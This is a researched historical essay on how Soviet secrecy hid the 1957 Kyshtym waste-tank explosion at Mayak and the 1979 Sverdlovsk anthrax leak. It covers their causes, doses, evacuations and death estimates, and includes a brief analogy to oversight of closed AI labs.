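# Accidents concealed by secrecy in Soviet weapons programs: Kyshtym 1957, Sverdlovsk 1979 and what they suggest for closed AI labs

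## The two secret programs and why their accidents still matter

Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk, both in the Ural region of Russia, gave their names to two serious accidents in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programs. On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym. Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues (2017) estimate that the explosion released 20 million curies of radioactivity (740 petabecquerels). About 2 million curies drifted off the site and contaminated a strip of land to the north-east, known as the East Urals Radioactive Trace. The Soviet government first admitted the explosion on 16 June 1989, almost 32 years later.

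In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. More than 60 people died of inhalation anthrax, the often fatal form caught by breathing in spores. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Officials did not confirm the true cause until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, the president of post-Soviet Russia, acknowledged it.

The same state hid both accidents, but two separate organisations were responsible for them, and they had different reasons to keep quiet.

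### One ministry for the bomb

From 1945 to 1953 the First Main Directorate ran the Soviet bomb project under Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief. After Stalin's death the work passed to a new ministry with a deliberately vague name, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. *Making the Russian Bomb From Stalin to Yeltsin* (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, 1995) describes how the ministry controlled the whole chain of production, from mining uranium and running the reactors that made plutonium to managing the waste and building the warheads, which it then handed to the Ministry of Defence. It also designed and built civil nuclear power stations. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International notes that the Soviet industry drew no clear line between its military and civil sides.

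Mayak was the oldest Soviet plutonium plant. Its first reactor started up in June 1948, and its plutonium went into the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949. People in the program had reason to fear failure. Cochran and his co-authors repeat a story that after the test, Beria supposedly gave the highest honours to those he would have had shot if the bomb had failed, and the next highest to those who would have received the longest prison terms. The story may not be true, and Beria died well before 1957, but many of the people who had worked under that threat stayed on.

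Three men held the minister's post in 1957, one of them as acting minister. The last, Yefim Slavsky, took over in the summer, about two months before the tank exploded, and led the organisation under slightly changing titles until 1986. He was thus in charge for all but the last three years of the official silence.

Mayak's workers lived in Chelyabinsk-40, now Ozyorsk, one of ten closed cities that served the nuclear weapons complex. Soviet mapmakers left these cities off every map. Each was named after a real city 50 to 100 kilometres away, plus a postal zone number, so an outsider could learn only its rough location from the name. Cochran and colleagues estimate that about 700,000 people lived in the ten cities, and a special regiment of the Interior Ministry guarded each site. Chelyabinsk-40 appeared on maps only in 1989. The 1957 explosion was therefore named after Kyshtym, a town that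 had no part in the accident but was on the map.

The historian Kate Brown, in *The Kyshtym Explosion*, describes how the closed cities chose and kept their people. Officials vetted applicants for political reliability and health, and those accepted signed an oath of secrecy. In return they got higher wages and better housing, schools and medical care than people outside. These comforts probably did as much as the oath to keep them loyal. In the months after the explosion some 3,000 employees quit and left the city, and a number of them later asked to come back because the shops elsewhere were so empty. Strikingly, the secret held even though those who left had seen fallout come down or heard rumours about it, presumably because they still kept their oath.

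Safety did get some attention at Mayak. *To the question of periodization of the creation of the radiation safety system at nuclear plants in the Urals*, by Bochkareva, traces services for measuring radiation doses and checking workers' health back to the industry's first years. But the plant lacked a strong safety authority outside the ministry that wanted the plutonium. Rostekhnadzor's *History*, the present Russian regulator's chronology of its own origins, shows no separate state committee for nuclear safety until July 1983. In the two decades before that, the ministry's own inspectors shared the work with a department of the Health Ministry and, from 1970, with the general industrial safety inspectorate. Most of the entries for those years concern power stations, but a secret weapons plant is unlikely to have had more outside inspection than they did.

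The ministry was therefore both producer and safety authority, and because hardly anyone else could get in, it was also the natural investigator of its own accidents. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group that has long worked on Russian nuclear sites, calls the organisation and its successors a "supra-ministry" that used its Cold War standing to wear down whatever independent regulation existed. Bellona is a campaigning group, but the trade press describes much the same pattern. According to Nuclear Engineering International, post-Soviet Russia set up a regulator with powers over military nuclear sites, then transferred those powers in October 1994 to the ministries that ran the sites.

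Even the 1989 admission came from the same Ministry of Medium Machine Building. Its first deputy minister, Boris Nikipelov, made it at a news conference for which the state news agency Tass gave no time or place, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Tass put the release at 2 million curies and reported no casualties. That figure covered only the material that left the site. *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) reports that roughly nine tenths of what the tank threw out fell close to it. Counting only what left the site is a defensible way to define a release, but Tass's readers could not have known that the figure excluded the rest.

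A fuller account followed within weeks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, received it in July 1989, according to Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 1998). The IAEA's *Report On a Radiological Accident in the Southern Urals* shows that Soviet specialists wrote this account too, in response to concern abroad.

### The biological program and the treaty

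The Soviet biological weapons program dated from the 1920s and at its largest employed up to 65,000 people at dozens of secret sites. It had a military arm and an arm that passed as civilian. The Ministry of Defence ran the military laboratories, including Compound 19. The other arm was Biopreparat, an association the Soviet government created in April 1974, officially to produce vaccines and other medicines. Its first head was a major general of the reserves. Biopreparat did make medicines, but it also ran institutes that bred more dangerous strains of bacteria and viruses, and factories that could switch from civilian products to weapons agents in wartime.

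The anthrax of 1979 came from the military arm, not Biopreparat, but an honest explanation of the accident would have risked exposing Biopreparat too. Foreign governments that began asking what the army was doing with anthrax in Sverdlovsk might soon have asked about Biopreparat's institutes and factories elsewhere, which had 30,000 to 40,000 staff. The West got its first good account of Biopreparat only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain.

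Until the mid-1970s, a leak of weapons anthrax would have been a scandal, but it would have broken no treaty. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using biological weapons but not developing or keeping them, and the Soviet Union had reserved the right to use them in retaliation. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took formal custody of the treaty. Biopreparat was created in 1974, two years after the signing, and the Sverdlovsk accident happened in 1979, four years after the ban took effect.

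Moscow could have admitted to an anthrax leak without admitting to a breach of the Convention, which allows work with dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, in quantities that suit those purposes. A vaccine laboratory can have an accident too. But vaccine research does not easily explain why spores drifted out of a military compound in a form that people could inhale, and in sufficient quantity to kill dozens of them. Any true account of the accident would have raised the question of why the army had the material at all. Yeltsin's later admission is consistent with this reading, since he acknowledged the offensive weapons program when he acknowledged the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths.

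No such treaty applied to Mayak. The Soviet Union could legally make plutonium for bombs in 1957, and everyone knew it had bombs. Admitting the accident would have damaged Soviet prestige and drawn attention to the plant, but it would not have revealed an illegal program.

### Three kinds of secrecy

"Secrecy" in these programs covers several things: keeping information from the public, from other people in the same program, and from any outside body that could act on it. A program can have one kind of secrecy without the others, and each does a different kind of damage.

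Secrecy from the public hurts people who could otherwise protect themselves. Years before the tank exploded, Mayak was putting radioactive waste into the Techa River, the main source of drinking water for many people on its banks. Cochran and colleagues report that about 124,000 people along the river system received raised doses of radiation and that nobody warned them. Brown describes how, after the explosion, soldiers in protective suits made farmers bury their harvest with their bare hands. In 1989 Tass explained the long silence about the explosion by the plant's military role. That is a fair reason to hide a plant's output from foreign governments, but a much weaker one for not telling farmers why they had to bury their crops.

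The programs often kept their own people uninformed as well. Both organisations told each person only what the job required, because people cannot pass on to a spy what they do not know. Sometimes people in the same nuclear laboratory did not know what their colleagues were working on. Cochran and colleagues cite Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, as saying that some of the scientists who built it learned only decades later that it was a copy of the American one. This kind of secrecy most directly affects whether anyone learns from an accident. The Soviet Union had two more plutonium plants, in closed cities in Siberia, and their engineers could use a warning from Mayak only if someone decided that they were allowed to have it.

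To protect people from a secret program, an outside body needs the power to act as well as knowledge. American intelligence had heard of the Kyshtym explosion long before 1989, and a CIA file that became public in 1977 quoted Soviet sources who believed that hundreds had died. This did not help people living near Mayak, because the CIA could not inspect the plant, order an evacuation or fix a cooling system, and had no duty to try. A regulator, a court, a parliament or a treaty inspectorate might have had such powers. In *The Russian Nuclear Industry and Public Oversight*, Nikitin (2018) recalls that before the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 the whole nuclear subject was taboo and the public had no means of oversight. Nikitin's definition of "the public" includes local authorities, scientific bodies and the industry's own staff.

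The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Under heavy political pressure, the Soviet Union let foreign inspectors into four Biopreparat sites in 1991, but the inspectors got evasive answers and found sterilised tanks and laboratories stripped of their equipment.

A weapons plant can be closed to the public and still admit cleared inspectors from another agency. People in every nearby village can also trade rumours about a plant that no authority is able to enter. Mayak and Compound 19 both had all three kinds of secrecy to a large degree, which makes the cases vivid but also makes it hard to tell which kind caused which harm.

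The same question now comes up for artificial intelligence. When a company sells access to an AI model, customers, academics and rivals try it out and publish what goes wrong, whether or not the company wants them to. Outsiders can't test the systems of a closed AI lab, meaning a company that develops advanced AI but releases no product or model. Such a lab may build very capable systems and use them only internally. If one of them behaves dangerously, employees will know first, and who else finds out will depend on the company's own rules and any reporting the law requires. A closed lab is very different from a Soviet ministry, and it has no closed city to keep its staff in. But it too could end up building the technology, overseeing its safety and investigating its accidents. The Soviet record, which came decades late and is still incomplete, shows how that arrangement worked.

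## How a waste tank at Mayak came to explode

Workers at Mayak dissolved used reactor fuel in acid and took out the plutonium and leftover uranium. Every batch left behind a large volume of radioactive liquid. The plant took more care with some of the strongest waste, which it kept in steel tanks. It poured the rest into nearby water, at first mainly a river and later a lake.

### The river and the lake

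Between 1949 and 1956 Mayak released 76 million cubic metres of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that rises among the lakes beside the plant. The waste carried 2.75 million curies, according to Сойфер, Дегтева and colleagues in *Радиационные аварии на Южном Урале (1949-1967 гг.) и их последствия*, a Russian account of radiation accidents in the southern Urals. Mayak released about 95% of it from March 1950 to November 1951, averaging 4,300 curies a day and reaching as much as 100,000 on some days.

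Some of this was policy and some was accidental. The waste tanks of the time overflowed, leaked and corroded, and cooling water carried part of their contents into the river. These losses, later known as "wild discharges", began in 1950, but the plant did not establish that they were happening until the autumn of 1951. Mayak therefore had trouble knowing what was happening in its tanks several years before one exploded.

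Some 39 villages stood along the contaminated banks. Metlino, with 1,200 people, was only 7 kilometres downstream and had the worst of it. In the summer of 1951 a survey team measured 5 roentgens an hour at spots on the river bank there. Four days on such a spot would have given a person a dose in the range that kills half of those who receive it. Few people can have stayed that long, but Cochran and colleagues report that Metlino's inhabitants received 140 rem on average, or 1.4 sieverts. (The sievert is the modern unit of radiation dose to the body. Natural background radiation gives a person about two thousandths of a sievert a year.)

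The authorities moved people out of Metlino between 1953 and 1956, and by 1960 they had emptied 19 more villages. Doctors later found 37 cases of leukaemia among the 28,100 people who had received substantial doses from the river, compared with an expected 14 to 23. The U.S. Department of Energy (2020) summarised preliminary results that use newer dose estimates and still indicate an excess of leukaemia, as well as an excess of solid cancers.

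In September 1951 the plant began sending its waste to Lake Karachay instead. The lake covered 45 hectares, was two to three metres deep and had no outlet stream, so it must have looked like a safe place to store waste. By 1990 it held about 120 million curies, six times as much as the tank that exploded. A person near the discharge pipe would have received a lethal dose within an hour. Radioactive water seeped from the lake into the ground, and in 1967, after the water level dropped, wind blew dried mud containing about 600 curies over land where some 41,500 people lived.

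### Tanks of fuel and oxidiser

A store built for the most radioactive waste opened in 1953. It was a buried concrete trench with walls 1.5 metres thick and room for 20 stainless steel tanks, each holding 300 cubic metres. Radioactive decay heated the waste, so the tanks stood in water that flowed through a narrow gap between the steel and the concrete and carried the heat away. After about a year, when the waste had become less radioactive, workers put it through the separation process again to recover more plutonium and uranium.

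The waste was dangerous because of its chemistry as well as its radioactivity. *The 1957 Kyshtym disaster* (Naseer, 2023), an article for chemical engineers, reports that Mayak extracted its plutonium with nitric acid and acetates, a method that Western plants never used. This left as much as 100 grams of sodium nitrate and 80 grams of sodium acetate in each litre of waste. Sodium acetate burns, and sodium nitrate gives off oxygen when heated, which feeds the burning much as the nitrate in gunpowder does. The two salts did not react while dissolved in water, but if the tank lost its cooling for long enough, the water would evaporate and leave them behind, mixed with radioactive material that kept heating them.

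### How the tank lost its cooling

Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995) give the most detailed chain of events in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, which set out to check the known facts against laboratory chemistry. In their account, the store's heat exchangers sat on its inside wall, where the design made them impossible to repair. In 1956 the plant shut down one tank's faulty heat exchanger, after plant specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without cooling. Nobody tried to restore the cooling for over a year, while the water evaporated and explosive salts collected at the surface of the waste. On 29 September 1957 a chance spark from a faulty measuring instrument set off the salts.

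Kabakchi and his co-authors relied on Soviet disclosures from 1989 and a later study rather than investigating these events themselves. They cite a Washington Post article from July 1989 for the crucial detail of the mistaken calculation.

Akleyev and colleagues give a different account, with no year-long gap and no spark. They write that the temperature-control system of tank 14 failed in September 1957. The tank no longer received enough cooling water, its liquid boiled away completely, and the salts heated to between 330 and 350 °C and exploded.

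Cochran and colleagues, drawing on a 1990 article by two Soviet specialists, explain why the cooling was so poor. Some of the monitoring instruments had failed, and the radiation in the trench was too strong for anyone to go in and fix them. As liquid evaporated, the tanks became lighter and gradually rose in their cooling water. This broke the seals on the pipes, and waste leaked into the water. The plant had to clean that water with the same equipment it used for the waste, and the equipment could not keep up, so operators switched from continuous to periodic cooling. In one tank without working instruments, the cooling failed altogether.

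In all three versions, the tank lost its cooling, dried out and exploded because of the nitrates and acetates in it. They differ on how long this took, which affects how we judge the people in charge. If the cooling failed in September, operators missed a fault for a few weeks at most. If it stopped in 1956, they knew about the problem for a year and had decided on paper that it was harmless. The versions might be compatible if the tank had been poorly cooled for a long time and lost the last of its water in September, but none of them includes this sequence.

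Laboratory chemistry helps a little in judging whether a spark set off the explosion. Kabakchi and colleagues heated samples of the two salts weighing about a tenth of a gram. Once the water had gone, a vigorous reaction began at 385 °C, at least 35 degrees hotter than the temperature Akleyev and colleagues give for the tank. The difference seems to imply that a spark was needed. But tonnes of salt hold heat much better than a small sample, so a reaction in the tank could have run out of control at a lower temperature without a spark, and both explanations are believable.

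### How big the explosion was

The blast threw the tank's metre-thick concrete lid 25 metres away and damaged two neighbouring tanks. Estimates of its force range from about 2 to 100 tonnes of TNT.

Kabakchi and colleagues show their working. They assumed that the tank contained 30 tonnes of dried salts, roughly one part acetate to four parts nitrate by weight. In that mixture the nitrate gives off just enough oxygen to burn all the acetate, and each kilogram releases 620 kilojoules of heat. TNT releases 4,520 kilojoules per kilogram, so:

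- 30,000 kg × 620 kJ/kg = 18.6 million kJ
- 18.6 million kJ ÷ 4,520 kJ/kg ≈ 4,100 kg, or 4.1 tonnes of TNT

For an explosion partly below ground, one formula gives the height of the cloud in kilometres as 0.85 times the fifth root of the force in tonnes of TNT. For 4.1 tonnes, this is about 1.1 kilometres, close to the reported height of one kilometre. With only 10% acetate, the same 30 tonnes of salts would have released less heat, equivalent to about 2.4 tonnes of TNT. With under 5% acetate, the salts would not have reacted.

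The 30 tonnes is an assumption and could be too low. A full tank at the concentrations given above would have contained about 54 tonnes of the two salts, equivalent to about 7 tonnes of TNT at the same heat per kilogram. If all 70 to 80 tonnes of material the explosion threw out had been dry salts, the equivalent would be 10 or 11 tonnes of TNT. The calculation agrees reasonably well with the 5 to 10 tonnes that Kabakchi and colleagues quote from a 1992 study by Oleg Bukharin. Glass (1997), in *Russia*, a Radio Free Europe report on the fortieth anniversary, also gives 10 tons.

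The popular figure of 70 tonnes of TNT or more is much harder to support. Cochran and colleagues give 70 to 100 tons and cite a commission that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, ordered in 1991, but they do not say how the commission reached that range. Naseer repeats it and cites Akleyev and colleagues, who give no such figure. At 620 kilojoules per kilogram, a 70-tonne explosion would have needed more than 500 tonnes of dried salts. An explosion that large should also have sent the cloud up to about 2 kilometres. Waste richer in acetate might have released more heat than Kabakchi and colleagues allowed for, but probably not enough to explain a seventeen-fold difference. The best-supported estimate is a few tonnes of TNT, perhaps as many as ten.

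### Where the radioactivity went

About 90% of the radioactivity fell within 5 kilometres of the tank, mostly as coarse particles. A steady wind carried the rest north-north-east. The cloud reached the area of Kamensk-Uralsky after 4 hours and Tyumen after 11, by which time the East Urals Radioactive Trace had fully formed.

Cerium-144, zirconium-95 and their decay products made up about nine tenths of this radioactivity and had largely decayed within two years. Strontium-90 and its decay product made up only about a twentieth, but strontium-90 has a half-life of almost 29 years, and the body builds it into bone in place of calcium. It became the main long-term hazard, and officials used it to map the contamination. Caesium-137 appears not to have been a main contaminant, although Naseer names it as one. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September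 1957* (2007) lists caesium at 0.03 petabecquerels out of about 74. The plant had already removed most of the caesium from this waste.

The outermost contour on the maps marked 0.1 curies of strontium-90 per square kilometre, twice the level that already existed worldwide. About 270,000 people lived inside it, in 217 towns and villages spread over 23,000 square kilometres. That is the number of people who lived where instruments could reliably detect the fallout, though writers often give it as the number affected. Officials treated land as contaminated only if it had more than 2 curies per square kilometre, and about 1,000 square kilometres did.

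The first people under the cloud were on the Mayak site. *Авария 1957 года* (Василенко, Аладова and colleagues, 2019), a study based on the plant's archives, counts about 5,100 people in its path. They included 228 shift workers from Mayak's plants, more than 3,800 soldiers, mostly construction troops, and 1,002 prisoners from a labour camp. The barracks and the camp stood 3 to 3.5 kilometres from the tank, and the next day the radiation there was 15 to 18 roentgens an hour. Workers in the main workshops had protective clothing and dosimeters, which record a person's exposure. The soldiers and prisoners had neither and did not know what had happened. The plant finished moving them out on 30 September.

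Together the soldiers and prisoners received an estimated 457,000 person-roentgens (the sum of everyone's individual doses), or more than 90 roentgens each on average, which is roughly the level at which symptoms of radiation sickness can begin. Nobody measured these doses at the time, so the researchers calculated them from radiation levels on the ground and the hours people probably spent outdoors or in poorly shielded buildings.

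The clean-up lasted until the end of 1959, and plutonium production continued throughout. About 38,500 people took part, including those caught by the cloud. Machines spread 93,500 cubic metres of clean soil around the waste store, and by the end of March 1958 radiation there had fallen 500-fold. The ministry allowed each person 0.8 roentgens a day in the worst areas. Anyone who reached a total of 25 roentgens went to cleaner work for three months and then had to come back. About 10,500 people received 25 to 30 roentgens. So many doses just above the limit suggest that managers deliberately let workers reach it.

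### Moving the villages

Mayak's specialists measured radiation along the track on the night of the explosion, up to 105 kilometres out. Officials approved an emergency plan on 2 October, but residents of the nearest villages, Berdyanish, Satlykovo and Galikayevo, waited at least a week for evacuation, and those of other villages waited many months. The numbers and times below come from Akleyev and colleagues, and the average doses from Сойфер and colleagues.

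| Time from explosion to evacuation | People | Average dose |
|---|---|---|
| 7–14 days | about 1,100 | 0.57 sieverts |
| 250 days | 2,280 | 0.17 sieverts |
| 330–670 days | 8,300 | about 0.06 sieverts |

The head counts are uncertain. The table adds up to almost 11,700 people, while the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority gives 10,700. Figures for the first three villages vary from 600 to about 1,900.

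The people who left first had the highest doses because they lived closest to the tank. In one month at home they would have received 150 to 300 rads, according to calculations that Cochran and colleagues cite, and doses of that size make many people seriously ill. The first evacuation, though late, probably prevented much radiation sickness. Akleyev and colleagues conclude that the later evacuations were not justified on radiological grounds, since people had already received nearly all of the dose they were going to get, and the move sharply worsened their living conditions.

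Grain from the 1957 harvest lay in the open or under poor cover when the radioactive cloud passed, and people in many villages ate it. Only one laboratory in the Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk regions could test food for radioactivity, and it belonged to Mayak. Officials set no limit for radioactivity in food until May 1958. Akleyev and colleagues report that inspectors withdrew about 540 tonnes of food in the first two years, only 2 to 3% of the local supply. The Norwegian authority puts the amount at more than 10,000 tonnes, and it isn't clear why the figures differ so much.

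The damage to animals and plants was easier to see. Farm animals showed acute radiation sickness after 9 to 12 days and then died. In the worst-affected 20 square kilometres, every pine tree was dead by the autumn of 1959.

### How many people died

No one is reported to have died in the blast itself. The often-repeated figure of 200 deaths seems to have grown out of an estimate of cancer cases, not all of them fatal. *Kyshtym disaster* (2020), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article from February of that year, lists an "estimated 200 additional cases of cancer". The Wikipedia article now states that at least 200 people died of radiation sickness.

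Claims of "hundreds" of deaths are older. One appears in the CIA file that the Los Angeles Times described, and Deseret News' *USSR admits '57 N-blast at weapons plant* mentions a similar claim about radiation sickness, made before the official admission. Both were second-hand reports about a place no outsider could visit.

The medical evidence from the villages does not support such a figure. Doctors examined people from the three nearest villages within weeks and more than 2,000 others within ten months, and found no acute radiation sickness. Some people had low blood counts, which recovered within a few years. Sources conflict on chronic radiation syndrome, a slower illness that Soviet doctors diagnosed after long exposure. The copied Wikipedia article lists 66 cases, while Akleyev and colleagues report no signs of radiation syndrome among the people examined.

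Cancer takes longer to show up, and a doctor cannot tell a tumour caused by radiation from any other, so researchers can only compare people who had higher doses with people who had lower ones. Akleyev and colleagues made this comparison for 21,427 residents of the trace. By the end of 2006, 1,039 of the residents had died of solid cancers, and the researchers used a statistical model to attribute 26 of those deaths to radiation. The risk of dying from a solid cancer rose by about 6% for every 100 milligrays of dose (roughly a tenth of a sievert), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 12.5%.

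The lower end of that interval is almost zero, and the rise in risk with dose comes entirely from the people with the highest doses. The researchers had also lost track of more than a third of the group, who had moved away or whose fate was unknown. A later analysis, which ran to 2014, found a similar risk, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded people also exposed on the Techa. The fallout probably killed some villagers through cancer, and dozens of deaths is more plausible than hundreds.

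Naseer presents another number, 49 to 55 excess deaths, as an estimate for the explosion. That number is for people who lived along the Techa, and nearly all of the radioactivity in the river entered it before 1957.

All of these studies leave out the soldiers, prisoners and workers on the site. Василенко and colleagues put this group's total dose, from the explosion to the end of 1959, at about 820,000 person-roentgens, more than five times the total for the evacuated villagers. Cochran and colleagues use a rule of thumb of one cancer death for every 1,000 person-rem, and for gamma radiation a rem is nearly the same as a roentgen. By that rule, the group would have around 800 extra cancer deaths. The same rule gives about 150 for the evacuated villagers, well above the 26 in the cohort study, so 800 may be much too high. The original 200 may have begun as a projection of this kind. Still,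 if the accident did kill hundreds, most of them were probably conscripts, prisoners and clean-up workers.

### The ministry's inquiry

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran Mayak, investigated the accident itself. Slavsky, the new minister, reported the result to the Central Committee of the Communist Party. The ministry's commission held the head of the radiochemical plant and its chief engineer mainly responsible, finding that they had grossly violated the rules for storing radioactive solutions. Mayak's director, M. A. Demyanovich, took the blame and lost his post.

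The inquiry got the physical cause right. In his order to the ministry, Slavsky attributed the explosion to insufficient cooling, which let the tank heat up until its contents reacted with one another. Experiments at the plant's laboratory later confirmed this.

The verdict on the managers is partly fair. If Kabakchi and colleagues are right, the managers left a tank of self-heating waste without cooling for a year because of a calculation that nobody had checked well enough. But even a manager who followed every storage rule could not have repaired the heat exchanger or reached the broken instruments, and the plant had too little equipment to clean its cooling water. The ministry that blamed the managers was ultimately responsible for these problems of design and investment.

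## How anthrax escaped from Compound 19

The inquiry into the Mayak explosion left an official record of the cause, but no comparable record has come to light for the anthrax release in Sverdlovsk. After his 1992 admission, Yeltsin never explained how the spores got out, according to a Los Angeles Times article reprinted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

The date and place of the escape are much better established than its cause. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) used the victims' whereabouts and the wind to work out that the spores escaped from Compound 19 during the day on Monday 2 April 1979. They wrote only that the cause was still unknown. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who led the study, later told PBS Frontline that the team could not get inside the facility.

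The army opened the laboratory in 1949 on the site of an old infantry school, well outside the city. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, Sverdlovsk grew around it over the next fifteen years, but the Ministry of Defence still upgraded the site in the 1960s. The compound's apartment houses had room for about 5,000 people, and those of Compound 32, the army base next door, had room for another 10,000. A crowded district of small private houses lay to the south, and beyond it was a ceramics factory with about 1,500 daytime workers.

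### The missing filter

The usual explanation of the accident is that someone removed an exhaust filter and nobody replaced it. The best-known version comes from Ken Alibek, who became first deputy chief of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian arm of the weapons program, and left for the United States in 1992.

Alibek and Handelman (1999) write in *Biohazard* that Compound 19 worked around the clock in three shifts. A technician removed a clogged filter and left the supervisor a note that it needed replacing. The afternoon shift supervisor, Lieutenant Colonel Nikolai Chernyshov, should have entered this in the logbook for the next shift, but didn't. The night shift manager found nothing unusual in the logbook and ordered the machines started. Several hours later a worker noticed that the filter was missing, and the shift supervisor stopped the machines and had a new filter fitted.

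Alibek was working at an institute in Siberia in 1979 and did not see any of this. He first heard of the accident that June from a visiting colonel, who refused to give details. He later put the story together from people who had been at the plant and officers who had run the clean-up. In 1984 Chernyshov came to work at the plant Alibek then directed, and a colleague told the story in front of him. Chernyshov's hands shook, and he said nothing and eventually walked out. The book contains nothing closer to a statement from anyone directly involved. Milton Leitenberg, a researcher at the University of Maryland, attributes the story to Chernyshov's own narrative (Leitenberg, in *Correcting The Congressional Testimony of Dr. David Morens*), but no such narrative appears in *Biohazard*.

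Some support comes from a retired counterintelligence officer who had worked in Sverdlovsk. In a 1992 documentary, seven years before Alibek's book, the officer said that telephone intercepts at the laboratory had revealed that a technician forgot to replace a safety filter. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* recalls this testimony, which apparently has a different source from Alibek's account. It is probably the best reason to believe that a filter was involved at all.

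Scientific American gives a different version, based on interviews with people who worked in the city or knew people who had been inside the institute. The day crew removed two filters to check how well they were working, not because they were clogged. The crew later claimed to have told the operations centre not to use the machine until someone had replaced the filters. The night crew never got the message and started up as usual. Another filter then burst. A worker noticed at once, but the crew needed three hours to shut the process down.

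In every version, one crew knew a filter was missing and the next did not. The versions differ on how many filters were missing, why, and how quickly anyone noticed. Alibek's own accounts also differ. In the PBS Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said the gap lasted an hour and a half at most.

Alibek also dates the accident to Friday 30 March, but Monday 2 April is much more convincing. A scientist who worked at Compound 19 remembered hearing of the first death on that Monday, and Alibek suspects that the KGB altered the dates in the medical records. But five of the victims lived and worked in other parts of the city and had attended reserve classes at Compound 32, which began on 2 April. Meselson and colleagues confirmed the starting date from one reservist's diary, which the KGB is unlikely to have altered.

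The time of day is harder to settle. In both detailed versions a night shift restarted the machines, but the reservists were at the base only from 8:30 in the morning until the evening. The shifts may have changed at different hours than the accounts imply, or the story may have changed in the retelling. Alibek's informants got other things wrong. He writes that nearly everyone on the ceramics factory's night shift died within a week, but the 1994 study found only 18 patients from the whole factory.

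The first reports to reach the West described an explosion, and an American health official repeated this to a congressional committee as late as 2024. Leitenberg is firm that there was none. The army denied it too, and in 1990 a colonel at Compound 19 told a local newspaper that the institution had never had an explosion of any kind. That was probably true, but the journalist Natalya Zenova pointed out that it didn't rule out an escape through the exhaust (Zenova (1990), in *Military Secret*).

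### A message lost between shifts

If Alibek's version is roughly right, the technician wrote a proper note saying what was wrong, what had been done about it and what still needed doing. But the note went to Chernyshov, who was tired and at the end of his shift, and he forgot to record the problem in the logbook, where the next crew would look. The night manager did check the logbook, but without that entry, the afternoon appeared uneventful.

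Neither version mentions a lock or warning tag on the machine that would have stopped a crew from running it without a filter. Alibek says clogged filters were common, so removing one may not have seemed important. In the version with two filters, the warning reached the operations centre but went no further, although a day crew that expected to be blamed had good reason to say it had passed the warning on.

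Any factory that runs at night can lose a message at a change of shift, and secrecy did not cause this lapse. Secrecy mattered more once the night crew had discovered the mistake. Alibek writes that several senior officers learned of it but that nobody alerted the city or the Ministry of Defence in Moscow. In Scientific American's account, however, the leader of the night crew told the compound's commander, General V. V. Mikhaylov. Mikhaylov then told the ministry, which ordered him to keep quiet. If that account is right, reporting inside the army worked quite well that night, and the ministry deliberately stopped the news from going any further.

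### What the city's doctors saw

Inhalation anthrax looks like flu or pneumonia at first. The first recorded patient, a woman of 48, fell ill on 4 April and died a week later. Most of the others died faster, on average three days after their first symptoms.

The first recorded deaths came on 8 April. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, however, opens with the chief doctor of Hospital 20 telephoning a colleague on 4 April about two odd deaths from what looked like severe pneumonia. Deaths that early are hard to reconcile with a release on 2 April. Zenova checked at the city's registry office and found that the first patients at that hospital died on 9 April. But the 1994 study has no date of death for four of its victims, so some may have died before 8 April.

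N. Bezrukov, who ran the resuscitation ward at Hospital 20, told Zenova that patients began arriving one after another with a diagnosis of pneumonia. They died on ventilators despite enormous doses of medicine. After five or six cases, the staff suspected an especially dangerous infection. They assumed it was contagious, so they stayed at the hospital to avoid taking it home and waited for their own symptoms to begin. None of them fell ill, because anthrax does not normally pass from one person to another. Doctors certified the first six deaths as bacterial pneumonia and the last six as anthrax.

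The region's chief anaesthetist, B. Zislin, suspected the military early on and telephoned the regional health department to ask whether the military was responsible for the outbreak. Half an hour later the department called back to say that everything was fine with the military. Another doctor, who sat on the city's emergency commission, told Zenova that its members had no information and that officials politely but firmly advised them to keep silent when they asked questions.

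According to Dawn, hospital officials were told to prepare for an outbreak of an infectious disease, but not which one. None of the doctors Zenova quotes mentions even that warning. Some doctors, not knowing the cause, guessed wrong. Bezrukov concluded that genetic engineers had made a germ that targeted people of fighting age. But 22 of the 77 patients in the 1994 study were women, and when scientists later sequenced the bacterium's genome from two victims' tissue, they found no sign of engineering.

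Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release. By the end of that day, at least 21 people had died. From 12 April, ambulances took most people with a high fever or other signs of the disease to Hospital 40, which set aside areas for screening, intensive care and autopsies. The doctor on the emergency commission recalled that the city prepared about 500 beds.

A regional commission that included a Soviet deputy health minister took charge around 10 April. Teams from hospitals and factories visited patients' homes, disinfected kitchens and sickrooms, and gave the antibiotic tetracycline to the rest of the household. In mid-April, clinics in the worst-affected district began offering a vaccine to healthy adults up to age 55. About 59,000 people were eligible, and roughly 80% of them had at least one dose. Fire crews washed buildings and trees.

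Although meat was not the source of the outbreak, the official explanation blamed tainted meat, so Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in the city, and his colleagues spent months seizing and testing it. An article in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quotes him as saying they all knew the explanation was "utter nonsense".

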